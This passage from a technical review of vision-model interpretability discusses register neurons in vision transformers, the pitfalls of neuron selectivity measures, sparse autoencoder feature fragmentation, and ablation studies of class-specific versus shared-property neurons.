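The high-norm patches had lost much of the information about their position, and their original pixels were harder to reconstruct. But they contained far more information about the aircraft elsewhere in the picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to store global information. When they trained new models with registers, the spare tokens mentioned earlier, the high-norm patches disappeared.

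Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues later repeated the measurements in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They found that high-norm patches in the largest DINOv2 were about 2.5 times as likely as other patches to be in areas with little information. They also found such patches in several small models, though Darcet and colleagues had linked them to large ones. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) describes another proposed cause. A transformer's attention weights must add up to 1, so attention that isn't useful anywhere may collect on a few tokens.

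Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm patches to individual neurons. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, these patches first appear after the MLP in layer 6. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active on the highest-norm patch, and those whose activations they mapped were also active on all the other high-norm patches. They call these register neurons.

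To test whether register neurons cause the high norms, Jiang and colleagues took each neuron's highest activation in a picture, copied it to patches of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norms moved to the chosen patches wherever they were, even when the patches formed the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

They also moved the activations out of the image to an extra token that starts as all zeros, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. Setting the register neurons to zero instead lowered accuracy by about 20%. These neurons evidently have to be active somewhere, but not necessarily on the background. This is strong evidence that they don't represent what the background looks like.

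A register neuron could easily be mistaken for a background detector from its activation statistics. If it has an activation of 40 on four of 196 patches in nearly every picture, its activation frequency is close to 1, its label entropy is close to the maximum, and its mean activation per picture is about 0.8. In a picture with a large plain area, it might be active on eight patches, which would raise the mean to about 1.6. Its top-activating images would then show objects on plain backgrounds, as they would if the neuron detected those backgrounds.

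Register neurons may not be the only ones with this problem. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports that transformers use background patches more widely to represent the content of the whole picture. It gave each patch a score that should be highest on the main object, but the background often scored higher. Removing the highest-scoring half of the patches barely changed ImageNet accuracy. Registers reduced the number of high-norm patches but didn't remove the underlying problem.

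An SAE feature that is active on sand could therefore represent the turtle, because the patches of sand may contain information about it.

### Tests that would decide

None of these studies fully tested a candidate plain-background neuron. Three simple tests would distinguish the main explanations: changing the background while keeping the object, removing the object while keeping the background, and checking where in the picture the neuron is active.

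| Test | Plain-background neuron | Register neuron | Object neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the plain background with leaves | Becomes inactive | Stays active, perhaps on other patches | Stays active |
| Remove the object | Stays active | Probably stays active | Becomes inactive |
| Map its activation | Most of the plain area | A few patches | The object |

The first test works best with pictures of several objects, each shown on every background. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 for both a lemon and a mug on white paper, and 0 for both among leaves. Its response depends on the background, not the object. If it has an activation of 4 for the lemon on white paper and 0 in the other three pictures, it responds to the combination of lemon and white paper, so it isn't a background neuron. The Waterbirds pictures provide such combinations, but only for birds against land and water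 backgrounds. Someone would have to make a similar set with plain backgrounds and many kinds of object.

Pasting an object onto a new background can leave an unnatural outline, and a neuron might respond to that. Pasting the object onto another plain background would help control for this, since the outline would still be there.

The second test can also mislead, because covering the object with a flat colour creates another plain area, which alone could make a plain-background neuron more active. Singla and Feizi avoided black patches because ordinary classifiers never see such pictures in training. They added noise instead, which has the opposite effect here. Noise makes white paper less plain, so a true plain-background neuron should respond less. Photographs of empty backgrounds, like the feeder pictures without hummingbirds, avoid both problems.

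The third test's map is more convincing in an early layer, where a patch still mainly represents its own part of the picture. In a later layer of a transformer, it would help to repeat the test after moving the register neurons' activations to an extra token, as Jiang and colleagues did. A neuron that detects plain backgrounds should stay active on the plain area, while the register neurons would be active only on the extra token.

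A neuron that passed all three tests could still detect something narrower or broader than a plain background. Changing the paper from white to grey and then to blue would show whether the neuron responds to only one colour. A close-up of a plain refrigerator door would show whether it also responds to plain surfaces that are part of an object.

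## When do the statistics put a neuron in the wrong group?

A neuron can be put in the wrong group even if its statistics are correct. Its strongest activations may not be typical, two measures may disagree about it, or the class labels may be too narrow. A neuron that responds to many classes may also be polysemantic instead of detecting something the classes share. Another problem is that sparse autoencoders can spread one visual property over several features.

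### The strongest activations are a poor sample

Researchers often judge a neuron by its top ten or hundred images, which is reasonable if those images account for most of what the neuron does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) tested this on ResNet-50. Oikarinen and Weng set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation, averaged over its feature map, and calculated how much of the total change came from the top-ranked images.

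| Strongest images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

In the last group of layers, an image in the top 100 has about ten times the effect of an average image, but these images are so few that they account for only 2% of the total effect. In the first layer, an image in the top 100 has only about 1.6 times the average effect.

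These percentages probably overstate the importance of weak activations. Oikarinen and Weng ignored the sign of each change, so small helpful and harmful changes add up instead of cancelling out. Setting a neuron to zero also removes any constant part of its activation. A neuron with the same activation on every image carries no information about the images, but zeroing it could still change the network's output on all 50,000 of them. Replacing the activation with the neuron's mean activation would avoid this.

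Weak activations can change which group a neuron belongs to. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations, and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. Its top images therefore suggest a fairly narrow snow neuron, even though it is broader and polysemantic over its full range. Neuron 140 responds to different kinds of birds at different activation strengths, so its top images also make it look more specific than it is.

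The remedy is to sample the neuron's whole activation range. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to a neuron's maximum activation into eight equal bands and plotted each class's share of the images in each band. The upper bands contain far fewer images, so their shares are less reliable.

A neuron can also be described as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to all its activations instead of only the highest. On new images, activations predicted from such descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variance, so even descriptions fitted to all activations leave most of a typical neuron's behavior unexplained.

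### Different measures disagree

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on the same neurons. They recorded about 5,200 neurons in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. One measure was the class selectivity index described earlier, and another was the share of the images that activate a neuron most strongly that come from a single class. Earlier researchers had called a neuron an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images showed the same thing.

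| Neuron | Class selectivity index | Share of top 100 images from one class |
|---|---|---|
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 11% |
| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 1% |
| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 95% |
| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 97% |
| conv5.0 | 0.55 | 77% |

Neuron fc7.31 has the highest index of any hidden neuron in the study, but only 11 of the 100 images that activate it most come from one class. Its index of 0.94 means its average activation is about 32 times as high on its best class as on the others. But the other classes together have about 1,000 times as many images as a typical class, so even rare strong activations among those images can fill the top 100.

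A neuron with a high index for one class can have an index about as high for another, as neuron D did in the earlier example. Neuron fc7.0 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images is orangutans. In layer fc7, the average index was 0.848 for a neuron's best class and 0.831 for its second best.

Neuron fc6.1199 does well on both measures and looks like a detector for monarch butterflies. Of its top 60 images, 59 show monarchs. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified monarchs in the dataset, and another 72 don't activate the neuron at all. Gale and colleagues also found the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, giving equal weight to the share of monarchs above it and the share of other images below it. About 99% of the images above that threshold did not show monarchs.

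The 99% figure is a harsh test because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. If a neuron responded to every monarch and to just 5% of the other images, about 97% of its active images would be false alarms. Neuron fc6.1199 clearly responds more to monarchs than to most other things. It counts as class-specific if "strong" activations are only the top 60, but not if they include everything above the threshold that captures most monarchs.

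Gale and colleagues also tested neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. One neuron, in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, had the highest overlap score for buses in its layer. Its average activation was 72.5 on buses and 22.8 on other pictures, and it was active on 99% of buses and 82% of other pictures. But none of the 100 images that activated it most strongly came from ImageNet's three bus classes. Some of those images may contain an unlabelled bus, but it is unlikely that all 100 do.

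To help explain the disagreements, we can ask how many of the images that activate a neuron show the concept, and how many of the images that show the concept activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates why both questions are necessary. Suppose a neuron responds only to pets, and the dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

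| Proposed label | Active images that fit the label | Fitting images that are active | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If a neuron responds to pets, all the images that activate it fit both "pet" and "animal", so people who inspect only the top-activating images can't tell which label is correct. Looking only at the images that fit a label can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", because the neuron responds to dogs as well as other pets. The correct label is the one with the highest overlap between the images that fit it and the images that activate the neuron.

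Oikarinen and colleagues used two tests to check measures of how well a neuron matches a concept. One test removes half of the concept's correct labels at random, and the other adds extra labels. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. One measure that failed was the difference between a neuron's mean activation on images with the concept and on images without it. The class selectivity index is based on a similar difference, so it shouldn't be the only evidence that a neuron is class-specific.

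For neuron fc6.1199, the F1 score for monarchs is about 0.09 at the top-60 threshold and no more than 0.02 at the much lower threshold. A threshold between these two may give a higher score, which is a good reason to use a measure that covers all thresholds.

### ImageNet has 118 classes for dogs

Even a reliable measure depends on the labels. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 dog classes among ImageNet's 1,000, excluding wolves, foxes and wild dogs, though the competition's organisers count 120. Only three classes describe people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The dog-head neuron described earlier therefore looks universal, while a neuron that detects people in general would match few labels.

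Merging the dog classes shows which neurons look broad only because of the labels. A neuron that responds equally to all 118 dog classes and to nothing else has a label entropy of ln 118, or 4.77. Merging the dogs into a single class lowers its entropy to 0, because all its activation then comes from that class. A neuron that responds equally to 118 classes scattered over the whole dataset, about 14 of them dogs, also starts at 4.77, but merging lowers its entropy only slightly.

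| Neuron responds equally to | Entropy, 1,000 classes | Entropy, dogs merged |
|---|---|---|
| One breed of dog | 0 | 0 |
| All 118 dog classes | 4.77 | 0 |
| 118 scattered classes | 4.77 | 4.65 |
| Every image | 6.91 | 6.78 |

The merged values use each class's mean activation. If we added up activations instead, the dog class would count 118 times as much as any other, and the entropy of the neuron that responds to every image would drop to 6.34, making it look slightly selective for dogs. The original classes are still necessary because a poodle neuron and a dog neuron have the same score after merging (first two rows).

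Some ImageNet classes overlap. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that Indian and African elephants are also "tuskers", and that a "bathtub" is also a "tub". A space bar is part of a computer keyboard, and a car wheel is part of any car. A neuron that detects only wheels could therefore respond to half a dozen classes.

Coarser labels are easy to get from WordNet. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) added 473 broader categories to the 1,000 classes and searched for the combination of labels that best matched each neuron. They scored a match by the probability that a random image that fits the combination activates the neuron more than a random image that doesn't.

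The same neuron can get a narrow or a broad label, depending on the minimum share of images a label must cover. For neuron 88 in ResNet-18, the best match was "recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the images and had a score of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required a label to cover at least 0.5%, the best match was recreational vehicles and trucks other than pickups, with a score of 0.92. At 1%, it was a broad group of public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with a score of 0.82.

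This kind of score tends to favour small classes, and it failed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. A score of 0.96 means that a typical matching image ranks below 4% of the non-matching images. If only 3 in every 1,000 images match, about 40 non-matching images per 1,000 rank above a typical match, so most of the images that activate the neuron most strongly could show something else.

Another option is to measure how closely related the top images are, without choosing a level for merging. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with photographs of plants and animals. For each pair among a feature's top 16 images, the study finds the smallest biological group that contains both species, and averages how deep these groups are in the family tree. A single unrelated image affects only 15 of the 120 pairs, whereas it would distort the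 ontological coverage measure described earlier much more, because that measure requires one group that contains everything.

Groups based on meaning don't always match what a neuron detects. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* found neurons that respond to wheeled vehicles as a group, but some of them also respond strongly to mammals because the two groups share a pose. Merging classes by meaning would not make such a neuron look narrow, and it shouldn't, because the pose is a real property of both groups.

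### Do the images resemble each other?

If a neuron still looks broad with coarser labels, it could detect a property the classes share or be polysemantic. Class labels can't distinguish these two cases, but the images that activate the neuron might. The study of plants and animals also introduced the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar those images are to one another.

A separate model, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a list of numbers. The similarity *s*<sub>nm</sub> of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. The neuron's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving a value *ã*<sub>n</sub> for each image. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by both activations:

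$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The formula printed in the study divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. The team can't have used this formula for its results, because it would always give a rarely active feature a score close to 0, and the study reports scores up to 1.

Suppose two cats or two cars have a similarity of 0.8, and a cat and a car have a similarity of 0. A neuron that responds equally to 100 cats scores 0.8. A neuron that responds equally to 50 cats and 50 cars scores about 0.4, because about half of its pairs are a cat and a car. With more unrelated subjects, the score gets closer to 0.

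A high score together with high label entropy is good evidence for a shared property. For example, a feature for underwater scenes could respond to dozens of classes whose pictures look alike. A low score is harder to interpret. If DINOv2's embeddings of a fire engine and a strawberry are dissimilar, a neuron that detects red will get a low score even though it detects a single property.

A middling score is also ambiguous. If all pairs of images have a similarity of 0.4, the score is 0.4, the same as for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. But the individual similarities are then all about 0.4, whereas for the cats-and-cars neuron they are either 0.8 or 0. Clustering the images, as the study of polysemantic neurons described earlier did with image patches, reveals this difference.

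People's judgements mostly agree with the score. In 1,000 questions, 71 online workers saw the top 16 images for each of two neurons and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Each question got three answers, and the majority matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% for the largest differences. But the question was about similarity, so it doesn't test whether the score detects a property shared by very different objects.

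Scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same image model. CLIP's original neurons average 0.01 when DINOv2 measures the similarity between images, but 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP, which gives even unrelated images a fairly high similarity. SAE features on CLIP's last layer average between 0.12 and 0.23 with DINOv2, and between 0.54 and 0.62 with the smaller CLIP.

The gap between original neurons and SAE features comes partly from how the score is calculated. With DINOv2, the best and worst original neurons both score 0.01, about what we would expect if nearly all images had similar weights. These neurons can have negative activations, so rescaling gives a typical image a value well above 0, and the few images that activate a neuron strongly hardly affect the average. SAE features are inactive on most images, so those images have no weight.

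Very rare features can also get misleadingly high scores. The largest SAEs have features with a score of 1.00, which is possible only if DINOv2 gives the images nearly identical embeddings. These features are probably active on just two or three near-duplicates, so it makes sense to require that a feature be active on a minimum number of images.

### One region split into several SAE features

An SAE can make a shared property look rarer or more specific than it is by dividing it among several features. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens in vision transformers. An ordinary SAE processes each patch separately, and shuffling the patches would not change its training objective. The objective therefore doesn't favour one feature that covers a whole lawn over four features that each cover scattered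 pieces of it.

Suppose a lawn covers 100 of a picture's 196 patches, and a single grass feature has an activation of 8 on each lawn patch. Its mean activation for the picture is 4.1. If four features divide the lawn equally instead, each has a mean of only 1.0. Their activation frequencies also drop if only some of the four are active in each picture. If one of them is active mostly on grass under cows, it may look class-specific.

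Mencattini and colleagues found that neighbouring patches in DINOv2 predict a patch's activations better than random patches from the same picture do. They therefore built a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that divides its features into two groups. One group represents what a patch shares with its neighbours, and training penalises changes in these features from one patch to the next. The other represents local details, such as edges and small objects.

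Using photographs with labelled regions, researchers compared the F1 score of the best feature for each kind of region with that of a simple classifier trained on the same activations. Features from a standard type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) reached 57.5% of the classifier's score, and a new design raised this to 65.4%. Neighbouring patches in the same region also had more similar features with the new design. The improvement held for all four types of SAE they tried.

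The new SAE reconstructs DINOv2's activations less accurately, and most of the loss is at high spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency describes how quickly values change from patch to patch across the image, whereas activation frequency is how often a feature is active. A feature that covers the whole sky has a low spatial frequency, but it may be active on half the images in a dataset. Mencattini and colleagues show that SAEs fragment regions, but they didn't measure label entropy, so their results don't show how often this puts a feature in the wrong group.

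SAEs can also divide a concept by meaning. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines two versions of this problem. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones that hardly overlap. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but stops responding to some members of the concept, because activating both a "dog" and a "corgi" feature incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating "corgi" alone. If class-specific features absorbed 100 of the 118 dog classes, the dog feature would respond to only the other 18, and its entropy would drop from 4.77 to 2.89.

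One remedy is to look for features that are active on neighbouring patches or related classes, add their activations, and recalculate the statistics for the group. Training SAEs of different sizes also helps. If a universal feature in the small SAE corresponds to several class-specific ones in the large SAE, the classification depends on the size of the SAE as much as on the image model.

### A procedure for sorting neurons

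The order of these checks matters, because each one relies on choices made in the previous ones.

1. **Fix the pooling and the threshold.** Decide how to reduce each feature map to one number, and what counts as active, before looking at any results. The mean suits the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, because the network itself averages the map at that point. In earlier layers, it is worth calculating the maximum as well. Remove dead neurons, which have a selectivity index of 0 and so look perfectly broad. Oikarinen and Weng found none in three convolutional networks, but 5–7% in the last MLP layer of two vision transformers and 100% in that of a third.

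2. **Measure on held-out images.** Use one set of images to find a neuron's best class and another to calculate its scores. The best of 1,000 classes is always partly a matter of luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new images. Oikarinen and Weng used 70% of their images to fit descriptions, 10% to adjust settings and 20% for the final test.

3. **Compare with shuffled labels.** Assign the labels to the images at random and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best class. A neuron that is equally active on 20 random ImageNet pictures has an entropy of about 3, far below the maximum of 6.91, although it has no preference for any class. Only an entropy clearly below the shuffled value is evidence of selectivity. A standard significance test is less informative, because with 50,000 images even a tiny difference can be significant.

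4. **Repeat with coarser classes.** Merge the dogs, the overlapping classes and other close relatives, and use class means so that large groups don't dominate. If the entropy drops to almost zero, the neuron is specific to a group. If it stays high, the neuron is broad for some other reason.

5. **Inspect the whole activation range.** Look at images from several bands between zero and the maximum, and compare them within and between bands. For a broad neuron, check whether the images resemble each other throughout or form separate clusters. With SAE features, also check whether other features cover the rest of the same region.

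6. **Intervene.** Change the property that the neuron seems to detect and keep everything else the same, as in the background-swap tests described earlier. For neuron 136, this would mean replacing the snow in skiing pictures with sand, and separately replacing the dogs in snow-free pictures with other animals. If its activation drops in both cases, it responds to snow and to dogs independently, and neither label alone is correct.

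## Does the model depend more on class-specific or universal neurons?

Image classifiers depend on both kinds of neuron. Removing a class-specific neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on one or a few classes while barely changing the average. Removing a neuron that detects a shared property tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on many classes, especially if the neuron is in an early layer. Networks trained to have much less class selectivity than usual can classify just as well, so these results don't show that a network must have either kind of neuron.

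### Removing one neuron at a time

The dispute began in 2018, when Morcos and colleagues examined whether the class selectivity index predicts how much a network depends on a neuron. They tested a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They set one neuron at a time to zero on every image and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

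A neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage removing it did. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, which is close to no relationship. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. On ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information gave similar results.

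Most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons may even harm a network, and that studying such neurons one by one may be misleading. They also noted that they measured selectivity for classes only, so the results may not apply to neurons selective for a feature such as colour.

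### Losses that the average hides

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that a network's overall performance is the wrong measure. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and recorded the fall in accuracy for each class separately.

One neuron in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two losses account for 0.10 points, or about half of the overall fall.

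The effect is even stronger with 1,000 classes. Suppose a network correctly classifies 40 of the 50 validation images in each ImageNet class, so its accuracy is 80%. If removing a class-specific neuron makes it misclassify every image of one class, its overall accuracy falls only to 79.92%. If removing a universal neuron lowers accuracy by half a percentage point in every class, overall accuracy falls to 79.5%, a drop about six times as large. Average accuracy therefore makes universal neurons look more important, even if the network can't recognize some class without its class-specific neuron.

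This explains the ImageNet result better than the CIFAR-10 result. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so if accuracy on one class fell from 90% to zero, the average would drop by 9 points, which would be easy to notice.

Other neurons behaved like the bed neuron. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and for more than half of the neurons in the same layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Choosing the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat. If removing a neuron changed the outcome on 10 of each class's 200 test images, at random and for better or worse, the worst-affected class would lose about 4 or 5 points by chance. Losses above 10 points are unlikely to be noise alone, and removing random mixtures of neurons did less damage to individual classes than removing single neurons.

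Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the earlier finding. In their AlexNet, removing more selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. A simple classifier given a neuron's selectivity for every class could predict the worst-affected class 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess.

A large loss in one class doesn't prove a neuron is class-specific, though. In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one neuron responds to trade signs on a white background, and removing it mainly hurt classification of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These classes have little in common except lettering or logos, so the neuron probably detects a shared property and matters most for classes with few other distinguishing features. It also seems narrower than a detector for plain backgrounds.

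Removing groups of neurons shows more clearly how classes share them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) ranked the 512 neurons of one convolutional layer by their importance to each scene class. Removing a class's top 20 neurons lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, which is close to chance. Removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6%, but the network's accuracy across all classes fell to 2.1%.

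Each class therefore relies on a small group of neurons, but those groups must overlap. The top-20 lists for 365 classes have 7,300 places in total, and there are only 512 neurons, so the average neuron is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Neurons that mattered to many classes were also easier to interpret than those that mattered to only one or none, as judged by how well they matched labelled concepts.

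### Redundant neurons

If several neurons do the same job, removing them one at a time can make each of them look useless. Suppose three neurons each add 4 to the score for "lemon", and the next-best class has a score of 7. The lemon score is 12 with all three neurons and 8 with any two, so the network still classifies the picture as a lemon after we remove one. If we remove two, the score falls to 4 and the network gets every such picture wrong.

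In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed neurons cumulatively, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked. They used small, fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, they had to remove about 250 of the 500 neurons, starting with the most informative, before the network lost all ability to classify, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

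They also found that selectivity was an unreliable guide to importance when they ranked all the neurons in a network together. Within a single layer, however, removing the most selective neurons usually did more damage than removing random ones. Neurons in later layers are more selective than those in early layers but also more redundant, so comparing neurons across layers can make selectivity look irrelevant or even harmful.

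Amjad and colleagues argue that this resolves the conflict with Morcos and colleagues, but it can only be part of the explanation. Morcos and colleagues also calculated correlations layer by layer, and still found negative ones in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network. That network used batch normalisation, and the relationship was weak in Amjad and colleagues' own networks with batch normalisation.

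A neuron can also be essential with no class selectivity. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two on-off neurons and two classes, in which an image belongs to one class if exactly one neuron is on and to the other class otherwise. Each neuron is on for half the images in each class, so its selectivity index is 0. Together the two neurons identify the class perfectly, but removing either one reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

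The redundancy of SAE features depends partly on the SAE's training. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a simple classifier on SAE features to recognise actions in videos. With a standard SAE, removing the 50 most important features lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, and removing 50 random ones made no difference. With an SAE trained to keep the same features active from one frame to the next, removing 10 features lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%.

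### Training networks to be less selective

Removing neurons can't show whether a network had to develop selective neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity index to the training objective to lower selectivity in some networks and raise it in others.

In ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on class selectivity raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60% and lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22. A stronger penalty lowered the index to 0.12, with accuracy about the same as without any penalty. At that level, a neuron's mean activation on its best class is only about 1.3 times its mean on the others, compared with 2.1 times in the ordinary network. Even stronger penalties reduced accuracy.

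On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity 20-fold lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Reducing it tenfold lowered the accuracy of VGG16, another convolutional network, by about 1 point.

Raising selectivity hurt performance in every network. Even the smallest increase lowered ResNet-18's accuracy, and the strongest pressure toward selectivity brought it down to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether this pressure had silenced neurons on most images, but most neurons were still active on at least 80% of images when the accuracy loss appeared.

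The penalty could move class information from single neurons to mixtures of neurons instead of removing it. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the mixtures with the highest possible selectivity. Those mixtures also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity hadn't just moved from single neurons to mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity they could find was nearly the same at every penalty strength, so the class information there had probably moved at least partly into mixtures.

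These experiments are good evidence that a network doesn't need highly class-selective neurons before its output layer. They don't show that an ordinary network can lose the ones it has, since the penalised networks had all of training to learn another solution. The timing of the penalty also matters, as Ranadive and colleagues found when they applied a strong one in the first epoch. We also can't tell from a low average index whether shared-property neurons, polysemantic neurons or a mixture of both replaced the selective ones.

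### Can another measure identify the important neurons?

In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) compared each neuron's activation magnitude, its class selectivity and the effect of removing it. They trained three copies of a small network, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They drew a map of each network that placed neurons with similar activations close together, and coloured it by each measure in turn.

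The three measures highlighted different groups of neurons. For example, the neurons most selective for trousers were not always the most active on a picture of trousers. This can happen because a neuron that activates faintly on trousers and not at all on anything else has a perfect selectivity score. Meyes and colleagues concluded that none of the three measures is enough on its own to show how important a neuron is.

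The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is rough. Meyes and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and took each neuron's magnitude from a single picture. Their removal measure also describes how unevenly the damage falls on the classes, not how large it is:

$$\text{AES} = \frac{\Delta_{max} - \Delta_{else}}{\Delta_{max} + \Delta_{else}}$$

Here Δ<sub>max</sub> is the largest change in accuracy for any class and Δ<sub>else</sub> is the average change for the other classes. If removing a neuron lowers accuracy only on trousers, the neuron scores 1 whether the drop is 50 points or 0.1 points.

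Weight size doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues found that removing neurons with larger total weights did more damage, both overall and to the worst-affected class. But in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) found at most about 25% overlap between the largest 10% of weights and the 10% whose removal most affected accuracy, compared with 10% expected by chance. They removed individual weights (single connections between neurons) rather than whole neurons, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

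A neuron can detect a shared property without being important for handling it. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied neurons that respond to speckle, a grainy noise, in a model that reconstructs missing parts of pictures. Restoring the activations of 36 speckle-selective neurons didn't improve the reconstruction.

### Churches, towers and petrol pumps

SAE features let us compare a class feature with a shared feature in the same model. Vegard Flovik's *SALVE* (December 2025) does this with a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The SAE works on the whole-image summary that each model passes to its final layer.

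In ResNet-18, most classes had one dominant feature, which on average activated far more strongly on that class than on other classes. Weaker features often represented details, such as the surface texture of a golf ball or part of a golf club.

Flovik then changed the model's final-layer weights permanently. To suppress a feature, he reduced the weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> that connects neuron *j* to class *i*:

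$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0,\ 1 - \alpha |c_j|)$$

The number *c*<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly the feature contributes to neuron *j*, and *α* sets the strength of the edit. If *c*<sub>j</sub> is 0.4 and *α* is 2, the weight shrinks to a fifth of its original size, and if *c*<sub>j</sub> is 0, the weight doesn't change.

Suppressing the dominant church feature lowered accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other nine classes. For a picture of a church and a golf ball, suppressing the feature changed the model's answer from "church" to "golf ball". Results were similar for the vision transformer. Flovik also trained ten SAEs from different starting points. They learned different sets of features, but suppressing the dominant church feature had nearly the same effect each time.

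The tower feature was active on both churches and petrol pumps, because some old petrol pumps are shaped like columns. Strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches. Flovik attributes the small effect on churches to their other recognisable features, such as steeples and stained glass.

A shared feature can matter much more to one class than to another, even if it is equally active on both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a picture of a church the tower feature adds 2 to the church score and other features add 8. In a picture of a petrol pump, the tower feature adds 5 to the petrol pump score and other features add 1. Without the tower feature, the scores fall to 8 and 1. If the next-best class scores 3 in both pictures, the model still recognises the church but not the petrol pump.

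Suppressing the tower feature also slightly improved accuracy on chainsaws, and strengthening the feature reduced it. The model had apparently learned to treat a tower as evidence against a chainsaw. Accuracy on a class can therefore depend on a feature that is rarely active on pictures of that class.

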